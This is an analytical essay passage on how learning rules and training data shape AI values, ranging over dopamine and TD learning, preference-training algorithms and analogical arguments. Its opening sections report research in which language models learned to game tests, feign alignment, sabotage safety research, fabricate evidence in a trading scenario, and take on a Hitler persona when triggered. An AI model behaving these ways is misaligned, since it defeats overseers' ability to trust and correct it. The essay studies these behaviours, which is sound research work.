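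Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so the model has less to learn from them. The formula for the baby and the juice shows why this could work. If p is the probability that the model would already give a certain answer, training on an example of that answer strengthens the tendency to give it by

α × (1 − p)

which is the baby's formula with the reward set to 1. If the model would have given the answer one time in ten, the change is 0.9α. If an instruction has already made the answer 90 percent likely, the change is 0.1α, which is nine times smaller. A real network has an enormous number of tendencies that share the same weights, so this is only a simplified picture.

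The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and a new set in which the assistant expressed odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three produced broadly misaligned models, while matching sets of harmless examples did not. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment in each case, but the models still wrote insecure code. A sentence worded like a successful instruction that didn't mention errors in the code didn't help.

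An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows most clearly how earlier learning affects later learning. They first taught a small model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers, each with the instruction "You are Alice." The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. A fresh model trained only on the same German examples answered in German as Bob too. Both models learned from these examples by the same rule, but they generalized differently because only one had already learned to associate Alice with German. In another version, with capital letters instead of German, the association had a weaker effect.

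Inoculation doesn't change the learning rule. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which compares several such methods, describes inoculated training as standard next-token prediction on conversations with an added instruction.

A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in four other settings. In one, they trained a model on code that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training requests asked for code that would fail on every other input, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. In most settings, the better an instruction produced the bad behavior before training, the better it prevented the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

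What a model learns can depend on a single word in its training instructions. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, including the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" kept the model from becoming sycophantic. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

An inoculated model can still show the behavior. Tan and colleagues brought out misalignment in theirs with the apparently innocent instruction "You write secure code." Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers to personal questions that matched Hitler's biography, along with thousands of ordinary examples. When they later used the answer format from those 90 examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character."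 This prevented the behavior in nine models out of ten, as long as the instruction was absent afterward. When the researchers brought the instruction back, the nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, and some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

Training a model on its own answers helps somewhat. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the models learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time when it had learned from its own answers and about 22 percent when it had learned from another model's. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small add-on to the model's weights. In its basic form, the add-on strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than an instruction did.

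### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The experiments with insecure code used bad examples that researchers had chosen. A more realistic danger is that a model finds a bad strategy by itself during ordinary reinforcement learning. In late 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported using reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes in their tests, in a setting close to the company's production training. The models that learned to exploit the loopholes also pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers told the models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the models still did so but did not become misaligned more broadly, even though the tests rewarded the same programs in both cases.

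Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently replicated this pattern with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that a correct program would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers, and they gave it hints about both tricks. They trained the model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that has no critic.

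Jose and Stastny varied the reward by fixing the loopholes in one version, so that exploiting the tests no longer earned reward. They varied the environment by adding an instruction that described exploiting the tests as acceptable. Without the instruction, models that learned to exploit the tests became clearly more misaligned on an average of ten measures of misaligned behavior. Models given the instruction also learned to exploit the tests, but scored about the same as models that never learned to.

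In a third comparison, the researchers changed what the model had read before reinforcement learning began. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented exploiting tests as a useful way for developers to find faults, and trained the model on them. The model then spoke well of the practice and defended it in debates. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would have been 1 in 126.

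Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened a link the model already had between exploiting tests and misbehaving. Documents that created a new link worked as intended. When they connected exploiting tests with particular ethical positions, models that learned to exploit tests also took up those positions.

The evidence on reward hacking is mixed. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested in 2026. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that reward hacking learned in a small testbed carried over to tasks in other domains. So cheating often spreads to other behaviors or tasks, but how far differs between models and setups.

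### Is bad behavior a value?

One could object that all these studies measure how a system behaves in tests, which is not the same as measuring its values. A model that praises Nazis may be playing a villain, or it may have become worse at answering questions.

Measurements of misalignment call for some caution. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behavior. Models with similar rates can also misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Wang and colleagues' earlier report that 200 harmless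 examples fully cured a model trained on insecure code needs the same check. These findings weaken claims that a model has acquired a stable bad character. They also show that a model's behavior depends on even minor features of the training text, and they don't suggest that the learning rule decides it.

Tests that separate the possible explanations of an agent's behavior give better evidence about its goals. Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing the probability that a goal-directed agent would take a given path through a game, averaged over many possible goals, with the probability that a "device" would take it. A device responds to its immediate surroundings without a goal. In a small grid, one agent went to where the goal used to be. Its path had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the path was about 8 million times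 more probable under the first. Another agent had merely memorized one route and wandered when started elsewhere. Its path had values of 72 for the agent explanation and 69 for the device explanation, which slightly favors the device. The method needs a complete list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical outside small worlds, so it can't yet be used to find out what a language model cares about.

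Wang and colleagues looked inside language models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity in GPT-4o increased most after training on bad advice, then narrowed these to ten that strongly affected misalignment. The most important, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behavior.

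In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models whose weights are public. Increasing a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If they are right, these models misbehave in familiar ways partly because their training text contains so many stories about people who misbehave in those ways.

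A feature found in an already misaligned model might be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the relevant internal directions before training any misaligned model and comparing them with an equal number of random directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines the related question of whether the original model's representations already make the spread of bad behavior unsurprising.

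Researchers still dispute these explanations. *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that similar internal directions in different models don't show that the same components are responsible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another possible explanation, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to keep its characters distinct. If the model still became villainous, this damage could not be the whole explanation.

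A model's statements about itself are weaker evidence than its internal features. The model trained on Jose and Stastny's documents said that exploiting tests was fine and kept saying so under pressure, but it generalized from later training as if it had learned the opposite. Jose and Stastny suggest testing how deeply a model holds a belief by looking at how it generalizes from further training. The same test could be useful for values.

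Even perfect measurements would not settle what counts as a value. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved only when the conversation turned to fish or the sea. If a value has to hold across situations, this misbehavior is a triggered response rather than a value. Shard theory, however, treats values as influences that act only in some contexts, so the tendency to misbehave on these topics could be one.

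Researchers could go further and test whether a model, once triggered, works toward an end. They could block its usual way of reaching that end and see whether it finds another, as the baby does when the kitchen door is shut, or see whether it gives up reward to get there. The eight standard questions can't show this, because the model gives only a single reply to each. Jose and Stastny used a scenario that comes closer. A model working as a trading assistant learns that its program will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can choose to fabricate the evidence.

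## Where the learning rule does shape what is valued

Most of the experiments so far kept the learning rule fixed and changed something else. Testing whether the rule also matters requires changing it while keeping the rewards and surroundings the same. Learners that differ only in their rule often end up with different estimates and sometimes make different choices, so we can infer something about a learner's values from its learning rule.

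The formula for V doesn't include the learning rate, but it assumes that the learner weighs good and bad surprises equally, follows one policy and has a separate estimate for every state. Real learners can break each of these assumptions.

### Good and bad surprises

Ordinary TD learning gives equal weight to good and bad surprises of the same size. AI researchers have had success with a variant called distributional reinforcement learning, which uses many predictors. Some predictors learn faster from good surprises and others from bad ones.

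Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half of the time and to nothing the other half, and a unit's estimate for the cue is V. When the reward comes, the error is 1 − V, and when it doesn't, the error is −V. A unit that learns three times faster from good surprises stops drifting when

3 × (1 − V) = V

which gives V = 0.75. A unit with the opposite weights stops when 1 − V = 3V, at 0.25, and an ordinary unit settles at the average, 0.5. More experience doesn't bring them together, because the errors never vanish and only balance out.

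These differences can change a choice. Suppose food is always available and gives a reward of 0.6, while a companion gives a reward of 1 but is present only half the time. Without discounting, a learner that relies on the optimistic unit seeks the companion, while one that relies on either of the other units goes to the food. If the companion is always present, no surprises remain, so all three units value the companion at 1 and all three learners choose company. The weights therefore affect how much a learner values company only when the companion's presence is uncertain.

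Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for such differences among dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice. The mice received drops of liquid in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microliters, in random order. The researchers found each neuron's reversal point, the drop size at which its response changes from a dip to a burst. In ordinary TD learning, every neuron compares the drop with the same average, so all should have the same reversal point. Instead, some neurons reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. A 5-microliter drop raised firing significantly above its resting level in 13 of the 40 neurons and lowered it in 10. Reversal points from half of the trials predicted those from the other half, so random noise can't explain the spread.

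In a second task, cues signaled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of reward. Ten of 31 neurons had significantly optimistic responses to the 50 percent cue, and nine had significantly pessimistic ones. Chance would have produced about three across both groups. Neurons that weighted good surprises more heavily also tended to have higher reversal points, as the equation for V predicts.

On average, good surprises had 48 percent of a neuron's total weight. For an even gamble between 0 and 1, a unit settles on a value equal to this share, so the population as a whole is close to risk-neutral. An animal that averaged all its units would treat risk almost exactly as an ordinary TD learner does. Whether an animal is bold or timid depends on which neurons guide its choices, and the recordings don't show which ones do. In their DeepMind article *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson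 (2020) ask whether a brain that relied mainly on one kind of neuron would become impulsive or depressed, but leave the question open.

Later work found similar variety elsewhere in the brain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. A neuron's optimism with one set of stimuli predicted its optimism with another, so the optimism wasn't just a response to particular stimuli. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* reports that the bias of dopamine signals in the striatum varies by region, but cautions that linking this to distributional learning would require more specific tests.

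The source of the unequal weights is also unclear. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* interprets the mouse data as showing that the asymmetry is already present in the dopamine neurons' firing. In one of the models in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, two groups of striatal cells receive the same error but weight it differently. The evidence linking unequal weights to behavior comes partly from simulations, such as those in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which reproduce optimistic behavior in a risky choice and a coordination problem.

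### Near and distant rewards

Lowering the discount factor γ was enough to make learner B give up a distant companion for nearby food. Whether this counts as an effect of the learning rule depends on what γ stands for, and Jensen lists three interpretations. The agent may care more about reward now than later. Or γ may reflect the chance that the situation ends before the reward comes, in which case it describes the environment. Finally, γ may just be a tool that makes learning less noisy, which fits engineers' common practice of discounting during training but not during evaluation. The choice of γ clearly belongs to the learning method only in this last case.

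Brains don't seem to use a single discount factor γ. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice that had learned that each of four odors signaled water after a particular delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Neurons generally responded less to odors that signaled longer delays, but the drop was much steeper in some than in others. For example, water 1.5 seconds away is worth 61 percent of its full value to a neuron with a discount factor of 0.72 per second, but only 20 percent to one with a factor of 0.34. A neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with its discount factor in another task, which suggests that it is a property of the cell.

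People and other animals discount hyperbolically, meaning that the value they place on a reward drops quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. No single γ can reproduce this pattern. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed that a model made of many small learners, each with its own γ, discounts this way.

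For example, let a learner average two units with γ at 0.9 and 0.5. It can have a reward of 0.6, or wait two steps longer for a reward of 1:

| When the smaller reward is available | Value of 0.6 | Value of 1, two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| In five steps | 0.19 | 0.24 |

When the smaller reward is five steps away, the learner prefers to wait for the larger one, but when the smaller reward is available immediately, the learner takes it. A learner with a single discount factor γ never reverses its preference like this, because five more steps of delay shrink both values by the same fraction. So someone who plans to save and then spends may care about the same things on both occasions.

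Time horizons also differ between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that in rats, dopamine signals in the lower striatum reflect longer horizons than those in its upper, outer part. In *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, a γ of 0.66 best fit one presumed dopamine neuron in a monkey, and a γ of 0 best fit another, which reflected only immediate rewards. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* offers a physical explanation for discounting. The circuit responds to striatal activity with a burst and then a delayed inhibition. The inhibition is larger in total than the burst, and the ratio of burst to inhibition sets γ, so a burst nine tenths as large as the inhibition would give a γ of 0.9.

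A learner with several values of γ has more freedom in how far ahead it looks. In simulations, Masset and colleagues found that such a learner could work out when a reward would come regardless of its size, and could apply whichever form of discounting a task called for. A learner with a single γ can't tell a small reward soon from a large one later. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) take the idea further in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, treating the neurons as a map of possible future rewards instead of their discounted average. If an animal has such a map, its patience depends on how the rest of the brain uses it.

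### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning includes a task in which two close relatives of TD learning behave differently with identical rewards. An agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. According to lecture notes from UBC (2021), the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The agent usually takes the action it rates best, but one time in ten it moves at random to keep exploring.

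Both algorithms store an estimate, Q, for each action in each state, and they differ in one term of the error:

SARSA: δ = r + γ × Q(next state, action taken there) − Q(now)

Q-learning: δ = r + γ × (highest Q in next state) − Q(now)

According to *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online study guide, Q-learning finds the shortest path, about 13 steps along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA takes a safer route of about 17 steps, well away from it.

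SARSA learns the safer route because its estimates include the agent's own random moves. On the 13-step path, ten squares lie directly above the cliff. The agent moves randomly one time in ten, and a random move goes down one time in four, so the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of falling from each of these squares. Over ten squares, the chance of falling is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent, which lowers the average score by about 22 points per trip. The extra steps on the safer route lower it by only 4 points. Q-learning's estimates leave out the danger because they are always based on the best next action. Jensen found the same contrast in a version with a prize of 50 at the goal and random moves three times as frequent.

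SARSA is more cautious only because its agent sometimes moves at random. Without those random moves, SARSA would also rate the path along the cliff edge as best, since nothing would push the agent off. SARSA and Q-learning agents get the same reward for reaching the goal and the same penalty for falling, and differ only in whether their estimates allow for their own random moves. Recordings conflict on whether dopamine neurons use the best next action or the one the animal goes on to take. Resolving that conflict would tell us whether a brain's learned estimates allow for its own lapses.

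### Situations a learner can't tell apart

When a learner must generalize from shared features instead of keeping a separate estimate for every situation, the version of TD learning it uses can change the estimates it settles on.

Learner B, whose reward is 0.2 for food and 1 for the companion, comes to a fork between two trails. Both trails pass through forest that looks the same, and then the left one leads to the food and the right one to the companion. B can tell the trails apart but has only one value estimate for the forest. If B takes each trail equally often, and we ignore discounting, its estimate for the forest is the average of the two rewards, 0.6.

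One-step TD learning corrects the estimate for each trail using the estimate for whatever comes next. The forest comes next on both trails, so both end up at 0.6. Monte Carlo averaging skips the forest's estimate and uses the reward that finally arrives, which gives the trails 0.2 and 1. Between these methods lie the versions of TD learning with an eligibility trace, whose length depends on a setting λ from 0 to 1:

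| Method | Left trail, to the food | Right trail, to the companion |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD (λ = 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Monte Carlo (λ = 1) | 0.2 | 1 |

With one-step TD, B has no preference at the fork, however long it trains. With the other methods, it heads for the companion. Learner A, which finds only food rewarding, would also have no preference under one-step TD, so the two would behave alike at the fork even though they find different things rewarding.

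Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, worked out the general theory for learners whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that TD learning settles on an answer for every λ, provided that the learner updates on situations as it actually meets them. If some choice of weights gives the true values, it finds them whatever λ is. Otherwise the answer depends on λ. The shorter version of their paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives a limit on how wrong it can be:

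error ≤ (1 − λγ) / (1 − γ) × (smallest possible error)

With γ at 0.9, the error of one-step TD may be up to 10 times that of the best available approximation. The limit falls to 5.5 times at λ = 0.5, and at λ = 1 the learner reaches the best approximation. A given learner may do much better than these limits. Engineers still often choose a λ below 1 because it can speed up learning considerably.

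TD learning may never settle if the learner updates on situations in the wrong proportions or if its approximation isn't a weighted sum. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed an example of each in which the estimates grow without limit. They called the second example contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave this way.

The difference at the fork comes from B's mistaken idea of where the trails lead, not from risk or delay. If B could see the food and the companion side by side, it would choose the companion under any of the methods. A richer set of features would correct the mistake, so the rule matters here only because of a limit on what the learner can represent.

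### The same preferences, three algorithms

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test in language models. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on example answers, then train it on pairs of answers marked to show which one people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues applied three algorithms for this second stage to the same pairs.

Training with PPO, the actor-critic method also used for the CoinRun agents, starts by fitting a reward model to the pairs. PPO then makes highly rewarded answers more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and only trains the preferred answer to be more probable than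 the rejected one by a set margin.

To measure values, the researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92 percent.

In the most controlled experiment, the researchers used 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, the average probability that a small Llama model's answers supported immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO, and not at all with PPO. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the model had initially leaned toward support. PPO again changed almost nothing.

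Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its penalty, and a weaker penalty did produce larger shifts. To see how much the penalty's strength can matter, suppose a model is at first equally likely to support or oppose a position, and the reward model scores the supporting answer 1 point higher. If β is the strength of the penalty, training that fully maximizes the penalized reward makes the odds of support e^(1/β) to 1. The model then supports the position 52 percent of the time when β is 10, 73 percent when β is 1, and almost always when β is 0.1.

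DPO's formula comes from the same penalized objective, so in principle the two methods have the same target. Much of the gap between 0 and 0.53 may come from the settings and the details of training. The gap still matters, because someone who knew only that a model had learned from these preferences couldn't have predicted whether its stance would change.

Bhatia and colleagues saw much less movement in values with ordinary preference data, which aim mostly at helpfulness. They concluded that the first stage, fine-tuning on examples, sets most of a model's values. They mention a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which reports a similar pattern for the safety behavior of Google's models.

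The smaller shifts are still worth a look. On one widely used dataset, UltraFeedback, the average probabilities of supporting and opposing answers changed as follows:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

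PPO and SimPO made the model more supportive on both topics, while DPO mostly made it more opposed. In the controlled experiment, the marked preferences set the direction of the shift and the algorithm affected its size, but here the algorithm seems to have affected the direction too. The shifts are modest and concern only written answers, but they are evidence that an algorithm can influence which position a system takes, as well as how boldly or patiently it pursues a fixed aim.

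### Attitudes and aims

One way to separate the two kinds of effect is to offer a learner a choice between outcomes that are certain, immediate and visible. Learner A would still choose the food and learner B the companion, regardless of how heavily they weighed good surprises, how steeply they discounted future rewards, or whether they used SARSA or Q-learning. Someone who knew only the rewards would predict these choices correctly, but would mispredict choices that involve gambles or long waits.

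The learning rule isn't perfectly separate from values, because an attitude to risk can be part of what someone values. Two parents may love their children equally although one lets them climb higher trees. But if someone gambled with a stranger's life for a small gain, we would think they cared too little about the stranger, not that they were optimistic. Patience also limits which aims a learner can have, though it doesn't determine them. A learner made entirely of units like the monkey neuron with a γ of 0 could never work toward anything, so it could have no long-term commitments, whatever its rewards were.

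How far the learning rule shapes values also depends on what a value is. On Pober's theory, which equates desire with predicted reward, an optimistic learner wants an uncertain meeting with a companion three times as much as a pessimistic one does, because the optimist predicts a reward of 0.75 and the pessimist predicts 0.25. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, both learners want the companion equally, because the reward is the same.

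If the rewards and the environment are fixed, a learning rule can change how strongly and how cautiously a learner pursues what rewards it, and sometimes whether it learns how to get it. This influence is real but much smaller than the difference between wanting food and wanting company. The results on ordinary preference data are the main exception. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such data rarely differ in the position they take, so the data gave the model little guidance on immigration or climate change. A learning rule may therefore have the most influence on values that nobody meant to train.

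## How much support the dopamine match lends to theories of AI values

The dopamine match has some bearing on what AI systems will value, because a learning rule can make a learner bolder, more patient or more cautious. The match also gives good support to one claim behind brain-based theories of AI values, that brains learn partly from reward prediction errors. It gives little or no support to the theories' other, much larger claims, such as that a few simple rewards can grow into something like human kindness.

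### What an argument by analogy needs

Reasoning from the brain to AI is reasoning by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that an analogical argument lists known similarities between a source and a target, then infers that the target also has some further feature of the source. Here the source is the brain and the target is an AI system. The argument is that both learn from TD errors, and people come to care about one another, so perhaps the AI will come to care about people.

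The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance between two things makes a conclusion drawn by analogy somewhat more probable, unless we know the resemblance is irrelevant. Some resemblances are clearly irrelevant. For example, "has the same color as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. If one swan has the same color as another, the second has the same color as the first, and the same holds for congruent segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this shared logic that congruent segments do.

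In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for a good analogical argument. The source and target must share observable features, not just an equation. Within the source, those features must be causally related to the feature we want to infer. And the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these requirements sensible but too strict. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as a crooked path and the power to melt metals. He correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points.

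The dopamine match would probably fail Hesse's requirement of observable similarity, because a neuron and a computer program share an equation rather than observable properties. This alone isn't a serious fault, because a shared equation still supports conclusions that follow from it. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. Someone who has seen the pressure difference double when the flow doubles can infer that doubling the current will double the voltage difference, but not that the wire contains water. Similarly, the TD equation implies, among other things, that firing should drop when an expected reward fails to arrive, but it implies nothing about what the reward is.

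In a 2010 book, Paul Bartha kept the best part of Hesse's idea in two looser conditions. First, there must be a clear connection within the source between the known similarity and the feature we want to infer. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between the source and the target. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so we might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would judge this guess by writing out the proof for rectangles, noting which facts it uses, and asking whether any of them fails in three dimensions.

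For a learner with plenty of experience, the formula V = (I − γP)⁻¹r can explain the learned values V without the temporal-difference (TD) rule. It uses the rewards r, the environment's transition probabilities P and the discount factor γ. So even within the brain, the connection between learning from TD errors and caring about people is weak. Inferring an AI's values from the dopamine match has a further problem, because the learned values depend on the rewards, and an AI's rewards may be nothing like ours.

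We can infer little from a match on one factor. Suppose a used car's price depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. If two cars match on all six, we can infer one's price from the other's, but if we know only that they are the same make, we can hardly guess. A shared learning rule is likewise a match on one of several factors that shape values, and the rewards usually matter more.

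### Same reading, different clockwork

The argument from the match also assumes that the brain and the machine share a mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, warn against inferring this too quickly. They examined how researchers reason when an artificial neural network's activity correlates with brain recordings. Researchers often assume that a network does what people do if it correlates with brain data, so when they find a correlation, they conclude that the network does what people do.

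Guest and Martin object that the evidence supports only the reverse claim, that a network that does what people do will correlate with the brain data. Inferring from the correlation that the network does what people do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. They give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that both need winding.

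Their warning applies only partly to the dopamine match, which is much more specific than a correlation between a network and a brain scan. Recordings from single cells followed the TD equation from moment to moment, and stimulating the cells drove learning. This comes closer to identifying part of the mechanism, though ANCCR's defenders claim that a quite different mechanism produces many of the same responses. Even a shared learning rule would not imply shared values, just as two clocks with identical clockwork show different times if they are set differently.

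The dopamine match can be evidence for a theory of AI values without proving it, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether other mechanisms would have produced the same match. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 computer-vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. The models that best matched the scans differed in design, training data and training goal. For most visual areas, several models came so close to the best one that the researchers treated them as equivalent. On one measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did.

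Höfling and colleagues then tried a stricter test. Each visual area resembles some areas more than others, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. They asked whether a model that matched an area also reproduced its pattern of resemblances. Models that had looked equivalent now differed sharply, and even top-ranked ones often failed. The researchers conclude that an ordinary match may be enough for a tool that predicts brain activity, but that claims about a shared algorithm may need stronger evidence.

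### The test in probabilities

Evidence supports a theory only if the evidence was more likely on that theory than on its rivals. Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation:

P(theory, given the match) = P(theory) × P(match, given the theory) / P(match)

If 100 theories of AI values each have a probability of 0.3 before we consider the dopamine match, we should expect about 30 to be true. If a match has a probability of 0.8 whether or not a theory is true, we should expect one for 24 of the 30 true theories and 56 of the 70 false ones. Of the 80 theories with a match, 24 are true, so the probability that a matching theory is true is still 0.3. If the probability of a match is still 0.8 for true theories but only 0.6 for false ones, we should expect 42 false theories to have a match, and the probability rises to 24/66, or about 0.36.

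| Chance of the match if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the theory afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

These numbers are illustrations, and which row applies depends on which theories are being compared. Turner, Byrnes and Millidge disagree about whether reward, innate drives or language does most to form human values, but all three accept that dopamine carries something like a reward prediction error. The match was equally likely under each of their theories, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It is evidence against theories in which brains don't learn from reward at all. When the three are compared with those theories, the second or even the third row may apply, and all three gain support.

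Even this gain may already be part of the starting probability. If we already know something, learning it again can't raise a theory's probability, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the problem of old evidence. Neuroscientists published the dopamine match in the 1990s, and the brain-based theories of AI values came much later, from people who knew about it. Someone who already counted the match in reaching 0.36, and then updates on it again because an essay mentions it, will arrive at 0.43 without having learned anything.

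People who cite matches may also leave out the mismatches. Guest and Martin note that when a network matches the brain, researchers count this as evidence for the network as a model of the brain. But engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no change while a network labels it a gibbon. Researchers then tend to say that the network needs adjusting, not that it works differently from us. Selective reporting makes a match less informative. If researchers make ten independent comparisons between brains and machines, and each has a 20 percent chance of producing a match by luck, the chance of at least one lucky match is 89 percent.

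If a match raises the probability of a theory, a mismatch must lower it. If a match has a probability of 0.8 when the theory is true and 0.6 when it is false, a mismatch has a probability of 0.2 when the theory is true and 0.4 when it is false. A mismatch would then lower the theory's probability from 0.3 to about 0.18.

Much of the training of language models, including next-token prediction, DPO and GRPO, uses no critic and so produces no TD error. Anyone who cites the dopamine match to support a brain-based theory of language models should therefore count the missing critic against that theory. Shard theory's defenders can consistently ignore both the match and the missing critic, because their theory doesn't depend on the TD rule. Byrnes can ignore the missing critic because his theory isn't about language models.

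### Five claims to judge separately

Brain-based theories combine several claims, and the match doesn't bear equally on all of them:

| Claim | Does the match bear on it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brains learn from reward errors | Yes, directly | Experiments that separate TD learning from rivals such as ANCCR, and measurements of how much human learning works this way |
| Much of the cortex learns from scratch | No | Studies of what the cortex can do before it has any experience |
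| Crude rewards can yield rich values | A little, since it helps explain how a neutral cue gains value | The innate rewards behind a value such as kindness, and an artificial learner that develops the value from them |
| Values attach to things and not to reward | No | Choices in which an agent can have the thing or the reward but not both |
| AI systems will have human-like rewards and surroundings | No | The rewards and data that developers actually use |

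Byrnes and shard theory's defenders don't rely on the fifth claim, but anyone who concludes that AI systems will acquire human values the way humans do probably needs all five. If each claim has a probability of 0.7 given that the others are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.17. Raising the probability of the claim about reward errors to 0.95 increases this only to 0.23.

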